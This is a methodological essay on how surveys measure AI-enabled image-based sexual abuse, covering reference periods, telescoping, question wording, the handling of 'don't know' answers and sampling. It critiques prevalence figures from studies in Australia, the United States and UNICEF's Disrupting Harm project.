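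The better-known figure from the 2024 paper, 2.2 percent, is the share of respondents who reported that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a deepfake of them. It is not comparable with the 8.0 percent, which covers only making, but it does show why separate questions about each act are useful. If 1.2 percent reported making, about 1 percent reported sharing or threats but not making. Some of them may have received threats about videos that did not exist. Others may have reported only the act they had experienced most directly, since a deepfake must be made before it can be shared. An analyst who used only the question about making would have missed both groups.

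All these figures are a baseline for mid-2023. Nudify apps and chatbots that alter photographs have spread since then, and newer surveys have replaced the figures as estimates of how common the abuse is. To measure growth from the baseline, a new survey also has to ask the same question. If it counted AI-made photographs and found 4 percent, the rise from 1.2 percent could come entirely from including photographs.

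### Remembering and dating events

Umbach and colleagues asked about any abuse since age 18, which covers one year for a 19-year-old and 42 years for a 60-year-old. A long period captures more cases, which helps when the abuse is rare, but it makes the results harder to interpret. Of respondents aged 25 to 34, 33.0 percent reported some form of image-based sexual abuse, compared with 13.5 percent of those 65 and over, even though the older group had far more years to report on. Older respondents may have faced much less risk when they were young, or they may have forgotten more or been less willing to report it. The starting age also excludes abuse at school, so a 19-year-old whose classmates made a fake nude of her at 16 would correctly answer no.

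When a technology is only a few years old, asking whether someone has "ever" been a victim can make abuse seem to be growing even if the yearly risk is constant. Suppose that 1 percent of adults become victims of AI-made images for the first time each year. The share who have ever been victims would rise from about 1 percent after one year to about 4 percent after four, and journalists could wrongly report that the abuse had quadrupled. A question about the past 12 months would avoid this problem, but it would yield fewer cases and therefore wider confidence intervals.

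Dating errors matter more when a survey asks about a shorter period. People often remember an event as more recent than it was, and so report it as falling within the period when it happened earlier. This error is called forward telescoping. *Telescoping is not time compression* (1989) offers an explanation that doesn't assume a bias toward recent dates. In this model, people are as likely to date an event too early as too late, but their errors are larger for older events. Events from before the period are therefore more likely to be wrongly included than events within it are to be wrongly left out. The period ends at the present, so there are no later events to include by mistake.

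Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 respondents were victims in the past 12 months and another 100 only in the 12 months before that. If 10 percent of the first group misdate the abuse to the earlier period and 15 percent of the second misdate it to the past 12 months, the survey loses 10 victims and gains 15, for a total of 105. But if the abuse is growing quickly and the second group has only 40 people, the survey gains six and the total is 96. Telescoping may therefore inflate figures for a fast-growing abuse less than those for burglary, and the net effect could even be an undercount.

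Surveys can reduce telescoping by beginning the period with an event that everyone remembers. In *Since the eruption of Mt. St. Helens, has anyone beaten you up?*, Loftus and Marburger (1983) found that such landmarks reduced forward telescoping in five experiments with 1,694 people. The start of the school year served the same purpose for the college women. A national survey of adults might use New Year's Day, though the period would then be exactly 12 months only for people who answered on the following New Year's Day.

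A more thorough remedy, called bounding, is to interview the same people twice. The first interview marks the start of the reference period. In the second, researchers ask what has happened since and check each event against the earlier answers to avoid counting old events as new. The National Crime Victimization Survey can do this because it returns to the same addresses every six months. Bounding is expensive, and people who drop out between interviews may differ from those who stay. For a survey that runs only once, the answer choices can help. A Spanish questionnaire on digital abuse between dating partners, one of the 19 that Innovations for Poverty Action reviewed, includes the choice "not in the last year but before." This lets people report an older event truthfully, and they may be less tempted to move it into the past year.

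Landmarks cannot settle which date to use for hidden images. Someone may make an image in 2024 and share it in 2025, and the woman in it may find out in 2026. She knows when she found out, but she may not know when it was made or shared. If a survey asks in 2026 whether anyone has made such an image of her in the past 12 months, she can only guess. Asking when she first learned of it would produce a more reliable answer, but it would measure the rate of discovery, not of abuse. A survey should record the dates of both the abuse and its discovery where respondents know them, and state which one the estimate uses.

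### Order and definitions

Earlier questions affect how people understand later ones. After ten questions about AI, a respondent may assume that a question about altered pictures covers only those made with AI, and leave out one made in Photoshop. She may also start to suspect AI where she had never considered it. Screening questions about acts should therefore come before any mention of AI.

In the ten-country survey, the questions about victimization came before those about viewing other people's images, perpetration and attitudes. This order is sensible because respondents who have just admitted to sharing someone's picture may be less willing to discuss what happened to them, or may describe it differently. Another Spanish questionnaire, on abuse in teenage relationships, covers victimization and perpetration separately to reduce such bias, according to Innovations for Poverty Action.

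It also helps to ask all the screening questions before any of the details, because respondents who notice that every yes brings ten more questions may begin to say no. Umbach and colleagues put their five items in a single grid, which is quick, but they note that asking more than once is usually better because people may remember something or change their minds during the survey.

At one point in their survey, Umbach and colleagues told all respondents that AI could swap people's faces onto pornographic actors so that they seemed to be in a porn video, and that some people called this "deepfake pornography." This explained the term to people who did not know it, but left out nudified photographs and bodies generated from scratch. A victim of either could reasonably decide that what had happened to her was not deepfake pornography. If the description came with the later questions on attitudes,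 respondents had also had to decide without it whether a video was a deepfake. A survey that uses the term should define it immediately before the question that depends on it, and the definition should cover everything the researchers intend to count.

### Interviewers, privacy and distress

Respondents can answer an online questionnaire without saying aloud what happened, and Umbach and colleagues cite evidence that people under-report less in anonymous surveys than in qualitative interviews. But an interviewer can explain a confusing question or stop when someone becomes upset. Well-designed questions can also give people some privacy in telephone interviews. Fisher and colleagues told the college women that they needed to answer only yes or no to the screening questions, so a roommate in the room would have learned little from the answers. An online questionnaire on a shared phone or computer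 may reveal more, because the questions are on the screen.

Telling people the topic in advance lets them decide whether to take part, but it may also change who does. Some victims will avoid a survey about sexual images, and others will be keen to answer it. Umbach and colleagues explained the topic at the start and suspect that some people left because of their own experiences, which would lower the estimate. They suggest placing the questions in a broader survey of online harm. Respondents would then need a clear warning before the sensitive section and the chance to skip it.

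Offering a "prefer not to say" option measurably affects the prevalence estimate. When people chose it for all five items, Umbach and colleagues kept them in the total but did not count them as victims. These people made up 3.0 percent of the US sample. If all of them were victims, the US figure for image-based sexual abuse would be 27.2 percent instead of 24.2. That range is small enough to publish beside the estimate. Without the option, some of these people might have said no or left the survey.

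Questions about fake images can also upset people who have no reason to think anyone has made one of them. In the ten-country survey, a Danish woman commented that it was hard not to wonder whether she was already a victim without knowing it. The researchers gave all respondents details of support services in their own country and avoided countries where answering might be dangerous. Fisher's interviewers were trained to respond to distress and could offer a crisis line. Interviewers need protection too. At an April 2026 event that SVRI summarized, a WHO researcher listed interviewer fatigue among the problems of measuring technology-facilitated abuse, along with respondents' safety and the choice of reference period.

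### Testing how people understand a question

Researchers can find many wording problems before a survey begins by holding cognitive interviews, in which they ask a few people a draft question and then ask how they arrived at their answers. A participant might think aloud, restate the question in her own words or explain what she thought a phrase meant. The researchers then revise the question and try it on new people.

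For a question about altered sexual images, the interviewer might ask whether a picture is "of you" if only the face is yours, whether a bikini counts as nude, and whether posting a holiday photo publicly gives other people consent to alter it. Vignettes (short invented cases) are especially useful because participants can discuss them without revealing anything about themselves. Suppose a classmate makes a fake nude, shows it to nobody and deletes it. If half the participants say that the person in the picture should answer no, the question doesn't make clear that making an image counts. The participants should include people who have never heard of deepfakes, and researchers should repeat the interviews in each language. Native speakers checked the translations for the ten-country survey, but readers can still interpret a correct translation differently.

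Groups of women have already helped adapt questionnaires in this way. Innovations for Poverty Action held workshops in Nigeria and Uganda in which women discussed vignettes, and by April 2026 it was validating an adapted questionnaire in Uganda. Researchers developing an Australian scale to measure abuse in relationships consulted 38 young people and 17 experts, then tested the scale on 527 others.

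Statistical tests of a questionnaire do not replace cognitive interviews. Developers often report Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the answers to a set of items go together. The Cyberbullying Test, a Spanish questionnaire for teenagers, scores 0.91, which is excellent by the usual standard. But if everyone misread "altered" in the same way, the answers could still go together perfectly. Interviews can reveal such a misreading, though they involve too few participants to show how common it is.

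Some people understand the question and report an act that did not bother them. When Umbach and colleagues asked victims about harm, 274 wrote codable comments under "other," and 74 percent of those comments described no impact. One Australian man wrote that he and his friends were "all army boys who were having a laugh." Counting such cases produces a higher estimate than asking about "abuse" would. Whether they should be counted depends on whether the survey is measuring acts without consent or only acts that caused harm. A follow-up question about impact, with "none" among the choices, lets researchers report both.

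### A model set of screening questions

Survey designers want to keep questions the same so that they can follow trends, but they also need to cover new forms of abuse as they appear. The questions below describe acts that do not depend on any particular tool, so the wording can stay fixed while the follow-up questions change. These questions are a draft for cognitive testing.

The introduction should say that the person responsible could be a partner, friend, classmate, colleague or stranger, that respondents can skip any question, and that an event counts even if they told nobody. Each question offers the answers "yes, in the past 12 months," "yes, but only before that," "no," "don't know" and "prefer not to say." After all the screening questions, everyone who said yes answers follow-ups about what happened, when it happened, when they found out, and whether AI was involved.

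| Screening question | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|
| Has anyone made or changed a picture or video, without your consent, so that you seemed to be nude or doing something sexual? Include it even if only the face was yours. | Covers photographs as well as video, and both AI and hand editing. The last sentence settles whether the image is "of you." |
| Has anyone shared or shown a nude or sexual picture or video of you without your consent? Include fake ones and ones that only seemed to show you. | Separates sharing from making, and does not require the victim to know whether the image is real. |
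| Has anyone threatened to share a nude or sexual picture or video of you? Include threats about images you never saw or that may not exist. | Includes blackmailers who are bluffing, and victims who have seen only the threat. |
| Apart from anything sexual, has anyone made or shared a picture, video or sound recording, without your consent, that made you seem to say or do something you did not? | Covers cloned voices and nonsexual deepfakes, but also spliced recordings and impressions. The opening words prevent double counting. |
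| Has anyone pretended to be you in an online account, profile or chat without your consent? | Asks about the impersonation and not about whether a chatbot wrote the messages. |
| Has anyone sent you threatening or abusive messages, or posted them about you? | Does not ask the recipient to identify the author as a person or a program. A follow-up can ask how many messages there were. |

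## Asking whether AI was involved

Researchers need to find out whether AI played a part in the abuse respondents report. Some name AI in the screening question, and others ask about it only after a respondent reports abuse. Researchers could also ask what the victim saw and heard, then judge for themselves whether it suggests AI was used.

### Where AI enters the questionnaire

In *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, Steel (2026) asked about AI from the start, surveying 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 about sexualized images made with generative AI. Of these teenagers, 36.3 percent said someone had made such an image of them without their consent.

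Questions like these make it clear that fakes count, which helps a teenager who would not otherwise think of her face on another body as a picture of her. But a girl who believes a classmate made the picture in Photoshop will answer no, even if he used AI, and the researchers will learn nothing more about her case. They also can't calculate what share of the abuse involved AI unless they separately count abuse that did not.

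Asking about AI after a respondent reports harassment avoids both problems. Wolbers, Cubitt and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual extortion of Australian adolescents*, used this order in mid-2024 to ask about digital manipulation. Of 1,953 Australians aged 16 to 18, 220 said that someone had made demands and threatened to share an intimate image of them if they refused. The researchers asked those 220 whether the material was digitally manipulated, and 41.4 percent said yes. That figure includes editing by hand, so it doesn't measure AI use alone. But victims who didn't know whether the material was manipulated still counted as victims of extortion, as they would have if the follow-up had been about AI. The weakness of this order is that anyone who wrongly says no to the screening question is never asked the follow-up.

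Hate crime statistics offer a precedent for letting the analyst decide. A hate crime victim can see what the attacker did but has to infer why. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the National Crime Victimization Survey, therefore counts an incident as a hate crime only if the victim suspects bias and also reports that the offender used hate language, that the offender left hate symbols, or that the police confirmed the motive. It calls these kinds of evidence "classifying" and separates them from weaker grounds for suspicion.

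Among the hate crime victims the survey counted from 2011 to 2015, 99 percent cited hate language, 7 percent police confirmation and 5 percent symbols, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. The survey counts only cases with at least one of these kinds of evidence. This excludes most hate crimes without hate language, so the 99 percent doesn't show how common such language is in hate crimes overall. A similar rule for AI would probably exclude a larger share of real cases, because attackers often voice their prejudice, but someone who makes a fake image has no reason to tell the victim which software he used.

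| Way of asking | Main advantage | Cases it misses | False cases it lets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name AI in the screening question | Makes clear that fakes count | Victims who do not know that AI was involved | People who wrongly blame AI |
| Ask about AI after a yes | Counts victims whether or not they know the tool | Victims who thought the screening question did not cover fakes, and AI that victims overlook | People who wrongly blame AI |
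| Ask what the victim observed | Applies one rule to everybody | AI that left no evidence the victim could see | Cases with misleading evidence, such as a false claim by the offender |

### The Australian survey of 2026

*AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on AI from a general survey of young people. In March and April 2026, the researchers surveyed 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 through an online panel about abuse before the age of 18. In two screening questions, they asked whether anyone had ever used the internet or a phone to "share sexual images of you without your consent," and whether an adult had ever asked them, online or by phone, to "talk about sex or send sexual images." Respondents could answer yes, no or "don't know," or refuse to answer.

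Those who said yes then reported how often it had happened and how old they were the first time. For each of the two forms of abuse, the researchers also asked, "Did any of these incidents involve the use of any AI?" A note explained that this could mean making or altering images, making or changing a voice, or using a language model such as ChatGPT. The accompanying definition of AI was broad, covering any model able to "reason, learn and act autonomously to manipulate or generate content." Its examples ranged from ChatGPT and Character.AI to Grammarly, a writing aid, and FaceApp, which retouches photographs.

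A definition this broad covers abuse that a question about deepfakes would miss, such as an adult using a voice changer to pass as a teenager, but it also covers abuse by an adult who used Grammarly only to correct his spelling. The question also doesn't specify who used the AI. In the same survey, 14.6 percent of respondents said they had used AI to modify pictures of themselves. A girl whose former boyfriend shared a nude selfie that she had retouched in FaceApp could truthfully answer yes, although he had used no AI. Some victims may also have counted turning to a chatbot for help. Of the 188 who had told someone about the abuse, 18.7 percent had told a chatbot.

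The published AI shares are percentages of victims. Multiplying each by the prevalence of the abuse gives the share of all adolescents who reported AI-enabled abuse.

| | Image sharing | Solicitation by an adult | Either |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prevalence of the abuse | 6.4% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| AI share (95% interval) | 26.0% (17.5–34.6%) | 8.6% (4.4–12.8%) | 14.9% (10.8–20.0%) |
| Prevalence of abuse reported as involving AI | 1.7% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
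| Approximate number of respondents | 32 | 18 | 42 |

Of all respondents, 14.9 percent were victims, and by coincidence 14.9 percent of those 288 victims said that AI was involved. The survey's estimate of AI-enabled abuse is therefore about one adolescent in 45.

These results depend on few people, as the last row shows. If ten of the 32 who reported AI in image sharing had misunderstood the question, the AI share would fall from 26 to about 18 percent. Results for smaller groups are even less reliable. For example, the AI share was higher among boys than girls, but only 92 of the victims were boys.

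The two AI shares also differ in how much victims could have known. Cubitt and colleagues point out that victims will probably know whether they posed for a picture, but may not notice if a perpetrator used AI to look or sound younger. Victims approached by text have even less evidence to judge by. The 8.6 percent for solicitation must therefore include some guesses and miss some cases where the victim didn't notice the AI.

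### From victims to cases to friends

Later reports changed the meaning of the finding about image sharing. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking* (2026), a statement by the child-protection organization that helped fund the study, puts AI in "more than one in four cases" of image-based child sexual abuse. InDaily's *Child abuse reported to AI chat bots before SA parents* (2026) and Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026) also refer to one in four cases. All three present victims' belief that AI was involved as established fact. They also treat victims as cases, although most victims of image sharing had experienced it more than once and the follow-up question asked about "any" incident. If 100 victims reported 250 incidents, and 26 of those victims had one incident each involving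 AI, the AI share would be 26 percent of victims but only about 10 percent of incidents. Even for victims, "more than one in four" is too definite because the interval runs from about one in six to one in three.

Another widely reported figure from the study is that one in 25 (3.9 percent, with an interval of 2.9 to 4.8) had experienced abuse involving AI or had a friend who had. By the calculation above, about 2.2 percentage points come from respondents' own experiences, so the other 1.7 must come from people who reported only a friend's. If ten friends of one victim take part in a survey, all ten can be counted in the 3.9 percent because of a single case. Cubitt and colleagues believe that their questions undercount abuse among friends, because a respondent can report it only if the friend has mentioned both the abuse and the AI. This is a good reason to think that 3.9 percent is too low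 for victims and their friends combined, but it does not make the figure an estimate of how many adolescents are victims.

In Steel's American survey, 33.2 percent of teenagers said that someone had shared an AI-made sexualized image of them without consent, about 20 times the 1.7 percent in the Australian survey. Differences in who took part, or in what they understood by a "sexualized" image, probably explain more of this gap than Steel's naming AI from the start, because the two samples also differed in what respondents said they had done themselves. More than half of Steel's respondents (55.3 percent) said they had created at least one image with a nudify tool. In Australia, 1.7 percent said they had used AI to generate pornographic content, and 8.8 percent said they had used it to modify pictures of someone else.

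### Fakes that the screening question leaves out

Cubitt and colleagues took their screening questions from the Australian Child Maltreatment Study to compare their results with its 2021 data, which Walsh, Mathews and colleagues reported in *Prevalence and characteristics of online child sexual victimization*. Few people could make a convincing fake nude in 2021, so there was little need for a question about "sexual images of you" to mention fakes. By 2026 the same wording had become ambiguous, and a boy who decides that a fake is not "of" him will not be asked about AI.

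Some adolescents do count a fake as a picture of them. Wolbers and colleagues also used the words "of you," and 91 of the respondents who said yes then said that the material was manipulated. It is unknown how many others said no because the picture was fake.

Like the WHO item on shared photos, the Australian question leaves out threats and fakes that nobody shared. Cubitt and colleagues suggest that asking about AI let them gather data on deepfakes and altered images, but the question covered only images that someone had shared and that respondents considered their own.

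These gaps lower both the measured prevalence of AI-enabled abuse and the AI share, because the missing victims are more likely than the others to have been targeted with AI. Suppose the survey missed 20 people whose fakes were shared, and AI was involved in 15 of those cases. Adding them to the 121 or so victims of image sharing would raise the number reporting AI from 32 to 47 and the AI share from 26 to 33 percent.

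Adding questions can capture people whom a traditional measure misses. In Thorn's *As AI becomes part of kids' response to online harm*, 34 percent of teenagers reported an online sexual interaction by the usual measure. The figure rose to 45 percent when Thorn also counted deepfake nudes, sexual extortion and sexual images that young people had made of themselves. The increase combines all three, so it does not show how much deepfakes contributed. Researchers who need to keep an old question for comparison can leave it unchanged and add one about deepfakes after it.

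### What to do with "don't know"

Cubitt and colleagues let respondents answer the AI question with "I don't know" or "Prefer not to say," and counted both answers as no AI involvement. They concluded that their findings do not overstate AI's involvement and probably understate it. In an interview with InDaily, Cubitt called the one-in-four figure an "underestimate" by cautious researchers.

Their rule guards against one error, which is to count uncertain victims as victims of AI. It does nothing about people who say yes and are wrong. Let *Y* be the number of victims who say yes, *F* the number of those who are mistaken, *M* the number who say no although AI was involved, and *A* the number of uncertain victims in whose cases AI was involved. Then

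true number of AI cases = *Y* − *F* + *M* + *A*

Counting uncertain victims as no AI leaves *A* out of the estimate, but the estimate is still too high whenever *F* is larger than *M* + *A*. Suppose that 26 out of 100 victims say yes, 59 say no and 15 are uncertain. If 10 of the yes answers are wrong (*F*), 2 of the no answers are wrong (*M*) and AI was involved in 3 of the uncertain cases (*A*), the true number is 21, so a survey that reported 26 percent would be too high. The Australian estimate may well be too low, because the screening question leaves out some fakes, but counting uncertain answers as no AI doesn't establish that.

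Those answers are more useful for calculating a range. If *V* is the number of victims and *U* the number who are uncertain or decline to say, then

lowest AI share = *Y* / *V*

highest AI share = (*Y* + *U*) / *V*

The extortion survey asked victims whether the material was manipulated in any way, not specifically with AI. Of the 220 victims, 91 said it was, 112 said it was not, 15 did not know and 2 gave no answer. The share reporting manipulation is 41.4 percent if the 17 uncertain cases all count as no and 49.1 percent if they all count as yes. Leaving them out gives 44.8 percent, which assumes that manipulation was as common among them as among the other victims.

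As a share of all 1,953 respondents, the range is 4.7 to 5.5 percent. Another 18 respondents would not say whether anyone had extorted them. If all 18 were victims of extortion with manipulated images, the upper figure would be 6.5 percent. These ranges ignore sampling error. If the 220 victims are treated as a random sample, the usual margin of error widens the range among victims from 41–49 percent to about 35–56 percent.

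The main report on the 2026 survey does not give the number of uncertain answers about AI, so the table uses invented numbers for victims of image sharing.

| Uncertain victims (invented) | Range for the AI share | Range for prevalence among all adolescents |
|---|---:|---:|
| 5% | 26–31% | 1.7–2.0% |
| 15% | 26–41% | 1.7–2.6% |
| 30% | 26–56% | 1.7–3.6% |

When a survey has many uncertain answers, the rule for counting them can affect the estimate more than sampling error does. Readers can't see this from a single percentage, so analysts should publish the counts of yes, no, "don't know" and "prefer not to say" for each form of abuse.

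Researchers need another rule for "don't know" answers when they combine two forms of harassment. A victim who says AI was involved in image sharing but answers "don't know" about solicitation has still reported AI involvement. One who answers "no" about image sharing and "don't know" about solicitation is uncertain. Adding up the uncertain answers from both questions would wrongly count the first victim as uncertain, and would count anyone who was unsure about both twice.

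Only 7 percent of the extortion victims said they did not know whether the material was manipulated, but this does not prove that the other answers were accurate. Some victims may have received threats about images they never saw. Among victims who had only met the perpetrator online, 47.2 percent reported manipulated material, compared with 32.0 percent of those who had met the perpetrator in person. This difference suggests that the answers contain real information, because strangers are less likely to have a real intimate picture and so have more reason to fake one. But the pattern would look much the same if a moderate number of victims in both groups were wrong.

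### Recording how the victim knows

Researchers can do more about mistaken answers if they ask victims why they think AI was or wasn't involved. They have few tested questions to borrow. *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse*, a scoping review, found that 30 of 218 studies measured image-based sexual abuse and that only six of those 30 measures were validated. At least one of those six assesses belief in myths about such abuse rather than experience of it.

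A follow-up for a new survey could ask, "As far as you know, did the person who did this use AI to make or change the picture, video, recording or messages?" This wording excludes the victim's own photo filters and any chatbot she turned to for help. The answer options should be yes, no, "I haven't seen or heard it, so I don't know," "I've seen or heard it but can't tell," and "prefer not to say." For people with several incidents, asking about the most recent one is simplest. Wolbers and colleagues asked about victims' experiences as a whole, and they list as a limitation that they could not separate the incidents when an adolescent had experienced more than one.

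Everyone who answers yes or no should then say how they know, choosing as many reasons as apply. This includes people who say no, because "I remember taking that picture" is much better evidence than "it looked real." Reasons for answering yes also vary in how strongly they indicate that AI was used.

| How the victim knows | Strength of evidence for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The offender said so, or the victim saw the app or the request | Strong | Someone who shared a real picture may claim that it is "only AI" |
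| An expert, the police or a platform confirmed it | Strong if they examined how the image was made | A platform may remove an image without checking whether AI made it |
| The victim recognized the original photo | Strong that the image is fake, weak that AI made it | Anyone can alter a photo by hand |
| Someone else told the victim | Depends on how that person knew | The other person may be guessing |
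| It looked or sounded like AI, or it is a guess | Weak | Hand-edited and real material can look artificial |

Analysts can use these answers to publish several estimates and show readers how much the estimates depend on weak evidence. Suppose a survey finds 150 victims, of whom 40 say AI was involved, 90 say it was not and 20 are uncertain. Of the 40, 14 have strong evidence of AI, 14 only recognized the original photo and 12 are guessing or repeating what others told them.

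| What counts as AI | Victims | AI share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strong evidence only | 14 | 9% |
| Strong evidence, or a recognized original photo | 28 | 19% |
| Every yes | 40 | 27% |
| Every yes and every uncertain answer | 60 | 40% |

The 9 percent figure guards against mistaken yes answers much better than the 27 percent that comes from counting "don't know" as no. But it is probably too low, because most victims cannot get confirmation. Cara Hunter, for instance, went to the police and found that they lacked the expertise. Victims who guess may still be right, so the 9 percent figure should appear alongside the others.

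Researchers can test whether such questions work. The Bureau of Justice Statistics compared two versions of its hate crime questions in a small online test, after reviewing hate crime laws and victims' accounts from earlier interviews. A test for AI could randomly assign half the participants a screening question that names AI, and the other half a question about the act with AI as a follow-up. Because the two groups would otherwise be alike, the comparison would isolate the effect of wording, which comparing Steel's survey with the Australian one cannot do. But the test would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2 and 3 percent.

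## Sampling the public and young people

Even well-written questions produce a misleading estimate if the people who answer them differ from those who don't. Young people are especially hard to sample because parents and schools help decide who takes part. Teenagers may also be less willing to report harassment if a parent is in the next room or if the classmate who made an AI-generated picture of them is sitting beside them.

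### Households, schools and panels

In a household probability sample, researchers usually pick areas at random, then homes within them, then one person in each home. The survey for ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm in Serbia* (2026) used a three-stage random design that covered 99 percent of the population, and the response rate was 49 percent. Interviewers asked most of the questions aloud, but children entered their own answers about sexual abuse on a tablet.

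School samples cost less per child because a whole class can answer at once. They miss pupils who are absent or have left school, and they are vulnerable to clustering, since one boy with a nudify app can target many girls in the same school. A sample that happens to include such a school will overestimate prevalence, while one that includes none will underestimate it. Statisticians measure the loss of precision with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

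design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of pupils surveyed per school and *ρ* measures how alike pupils in the same school are. With 26 pupils per school and a *ρ* of 0.04, the design effect is 2, so 2,000 pupils give only as much precision as 1,000 chosen independently.

Opt-in panels are the quickest option. Researchers set quotas, such as a certain number of girls aged 13 to 15 in each region, and accept panel members until each quota is full. Youth Endowment Fund's *Children, Violence and Vulnerability Survey (2024) Technical Report* (2024) describes a method like this, chosen to collect answers as quickly as possible. Some organizations, such as Ofcom, the British communications regulator, combine an online panel with other methods to sample children.

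| | Household probability sample | School sample | Opt-in panel with quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Most people in private homes, but not children in residential care | Pupils who are in class that day | Only people who signed up, or whose parents did |
| Cost | High, because interviewers travel to homes | Moderate | Low |
| Privacy | Parents may be nearby, but a tablet hides the answers | No parents, but classmates may see the answers | No interviewer, but a parent may be watching |
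| Response | 49 percent in Serbia | Depends on schools, parents and pupils | Often very low: Cubitt and colleagues' panel survey needed 39,196 invitations for 1,894 respondents |

Privacy can affect the result as much as the choice of sample. In *Advancing the Measurement of Violence in and Around Schools*, Smarrelli, Kadzamira and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 6,000 children in Malawi, aged 8 to 12, to answer the same questions either face to face with an interviewer or on a tablet, with recorded questions played through headphones. In each group, some answered at home and some at school. Of those interviewed face to face at home, 14 percent reported sexual violence. Recorded questions raised this to nearly 31 percent and cost about one dollar more per child. Children also reported more sexual violence at school than at home, probably because they felt more certain at school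 that nobody could overhear them.

The children with tablets misunderstood more questions and failed more attention checks, although the results held after the researchers corrected for this. They also assumed that the additional reports were true. The experiment did not cover fake images, and teenagers may react differently. Still, it shows that two equally good samples can produce very different figures if the children in one have more privacy when answering.

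### What "nationally representative" can mean

Researchers use "nationally representative" in two senses. For a probability sample, it means that they chose at random whom to approach. For a panel survey, it often means only that the respondents match the population on a few characteristics, typically age, sex and region. A panel can match on all three and still contain too many heavy internet users, who probably face more online abuse.

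Weighting by age, sex and region cannot correct the estimate if victims are more likely to take part than other people of the same age, sex and region. Suppose a region has 1,000 girls aged 15, of whom 40 are victims, so true prevalence is 4 percent. If 15 percent of the victims and 10 percent of the others respond, the sample contains 6 victims and 96 others, and the estimate is 5.9 percent. To make the 102 respondents represent all 1,000 girls, the analyst gives each a weight of 9.8. The weighted count of victims is then 59 out of 1,000, which is still 5.9 percent. A separate weight for victims would correct the estimate, but to calculate it the analyst would need to know how many victims there are, which is what the survey is meant to measure.

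A larger sample doesn't correct the bias that arises when victims are more or less likely than others to take part. If true prevalence is 2 percent and victims are twice as likely to take part, the survey's estimate will average 3.9 percent, whether there are 1,000 respondents or 16,693, as in the YouGov survey. If victims are half as likely to take part, because the topic distresses them or a parent refuses permission, the estimate will average 1.0 percent.

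Probability samples have this problem too, since about half of the people selected in Serbia did not take part. But researchers at least know how many people they approached, and they can send reminders and check whether late respondents differ from early ones. With a panel, they rarely know whether victims are more or less likely to join.

### The survey behind the 1.2 million

The most widely quoted figure on AI-made sexual images of children comes from household probability samples. In *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (February 4, 2026), UNICEF said that "at least 1.2 million children" in 11 countries had disclosed such abuse in the past year. The data come from Disrupting Harm, a project of UNICEF, INTERPOL and ECPAT International, which campaigns against the sexual exploitation of children. With the polling firm Ipsos, UNICEF surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each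 country, and a parent or caregiver of each child. The samples covered 91 to 100 percent of each country's population. In Serbia, children counted as internet users if they had gone online in the previous three months.

*Through Children's Eyes* (September 2026), a report from UNICEF's research office, Innocenti, gives the exact wording of the question: "In the past year, how often have these things happened to you?" One item was "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me." Respondents could answer never, rarely, sometimes, often or very often, and the analysts counted every answer except "never" as a yes.

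The item covers images that nobody shared, which many surveys leave out. But it also requires children to know whether AI made the image, and none of the five answers is "I don't know." A child who doesn't know whether such an image exists will probably choose "never." According to UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), many children in the countries with the fewest young AI users did not know what AI was. Some children may also attribute a manually edited picture to AI. The Serbian report's section on AI-generated material includes a front-line worker's account of two 11-year-old girls who used Photoshop to put a classmate's face on a naked body.

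To get from the sample to the population, UNICEF multiplied three numbers for each country:

estimated victims = children aged 12 to 17 × share who use the internet × share who said yes

The September report gives the results for nine countries.

| Country | Share who said yes | Estimated number of children |
|---|---:|---:|
| Brazil | 3.0% | 501,666 |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 280,468 |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 179,625 |
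| Colombia | 2.2% | 95,968 |
| Dominican Republic | 4.1% | 47,364 |
| North Macedonia | 4.3% | 5,277 |
| Serbia | 0.6% | 2,254 |
| Armenia | 0.6% | 1,195 |
| Montenegro | 0.4% | 195 |
| Total | | 1,114,012 |

This total is lower than the 1.2 million because it covers two fewer countries, so it is not a sign that the abuse declined.

With about 1,000 children surveyed per country, these percentages mean that roughly 180 children in the nine countries said yes, including six in Serbia. Each yes in Brazil represents more than 16,000 children, and Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico together account for 86 percent of the total. If each country's survey were as precise as a simple random sample of 1,000, the 95 percent confidence interval for the total would be about 0.86 to 1.37 million, or about 0.75 to 1.48 million if clustering doubled the variance. UNICEF's statement gives no interval, and "at least"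 makes the figure sound like a minimum. It would be one if the only error came from children who do not know about images of themselves, but sampling error and mistaken yes answers can make the estimate too high.

UNICEF also said that the figure was 1 in 25 children "in some countries." Among the nine, this fits only the Dominican Republic and North Macedonia, and the nine-country average is 2 percent, or 1 in 50. For a share of 4 percent in a simple random sample of 1,000, the margin of error is

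1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) = 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points either way, which gives an interval of 2.8 to 5.2 percent. If clustering doubles the variance, the margin grows to 1.7 points and the interval to 2.3 to 5.7 percent, or from about 1 in 43 to 1 in 17. The highest results among 11 countries are also likely to be somewhat too high, because chance errors help put a country at the top. The sample in North Macedonia, which Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm in North Macedonia* (2026) puts at 1,005 children, would have included about 43 who said yes.

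In Pakistan, about 1.2 percent of children said that someone had made an AI sexual image of them, but only 0.1 percent said that anyone had shared a sexual image of them without permission. In a sample of 1,000, that is about 12 children compared with one. Perhaps most of those who made the images kept them or used them only for threats. Children may also find it easier to report a fake image than a real one, or some may have misunderstood the question about AI. The percentages cannot show which explanation is right.

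### From survey answers to headlines

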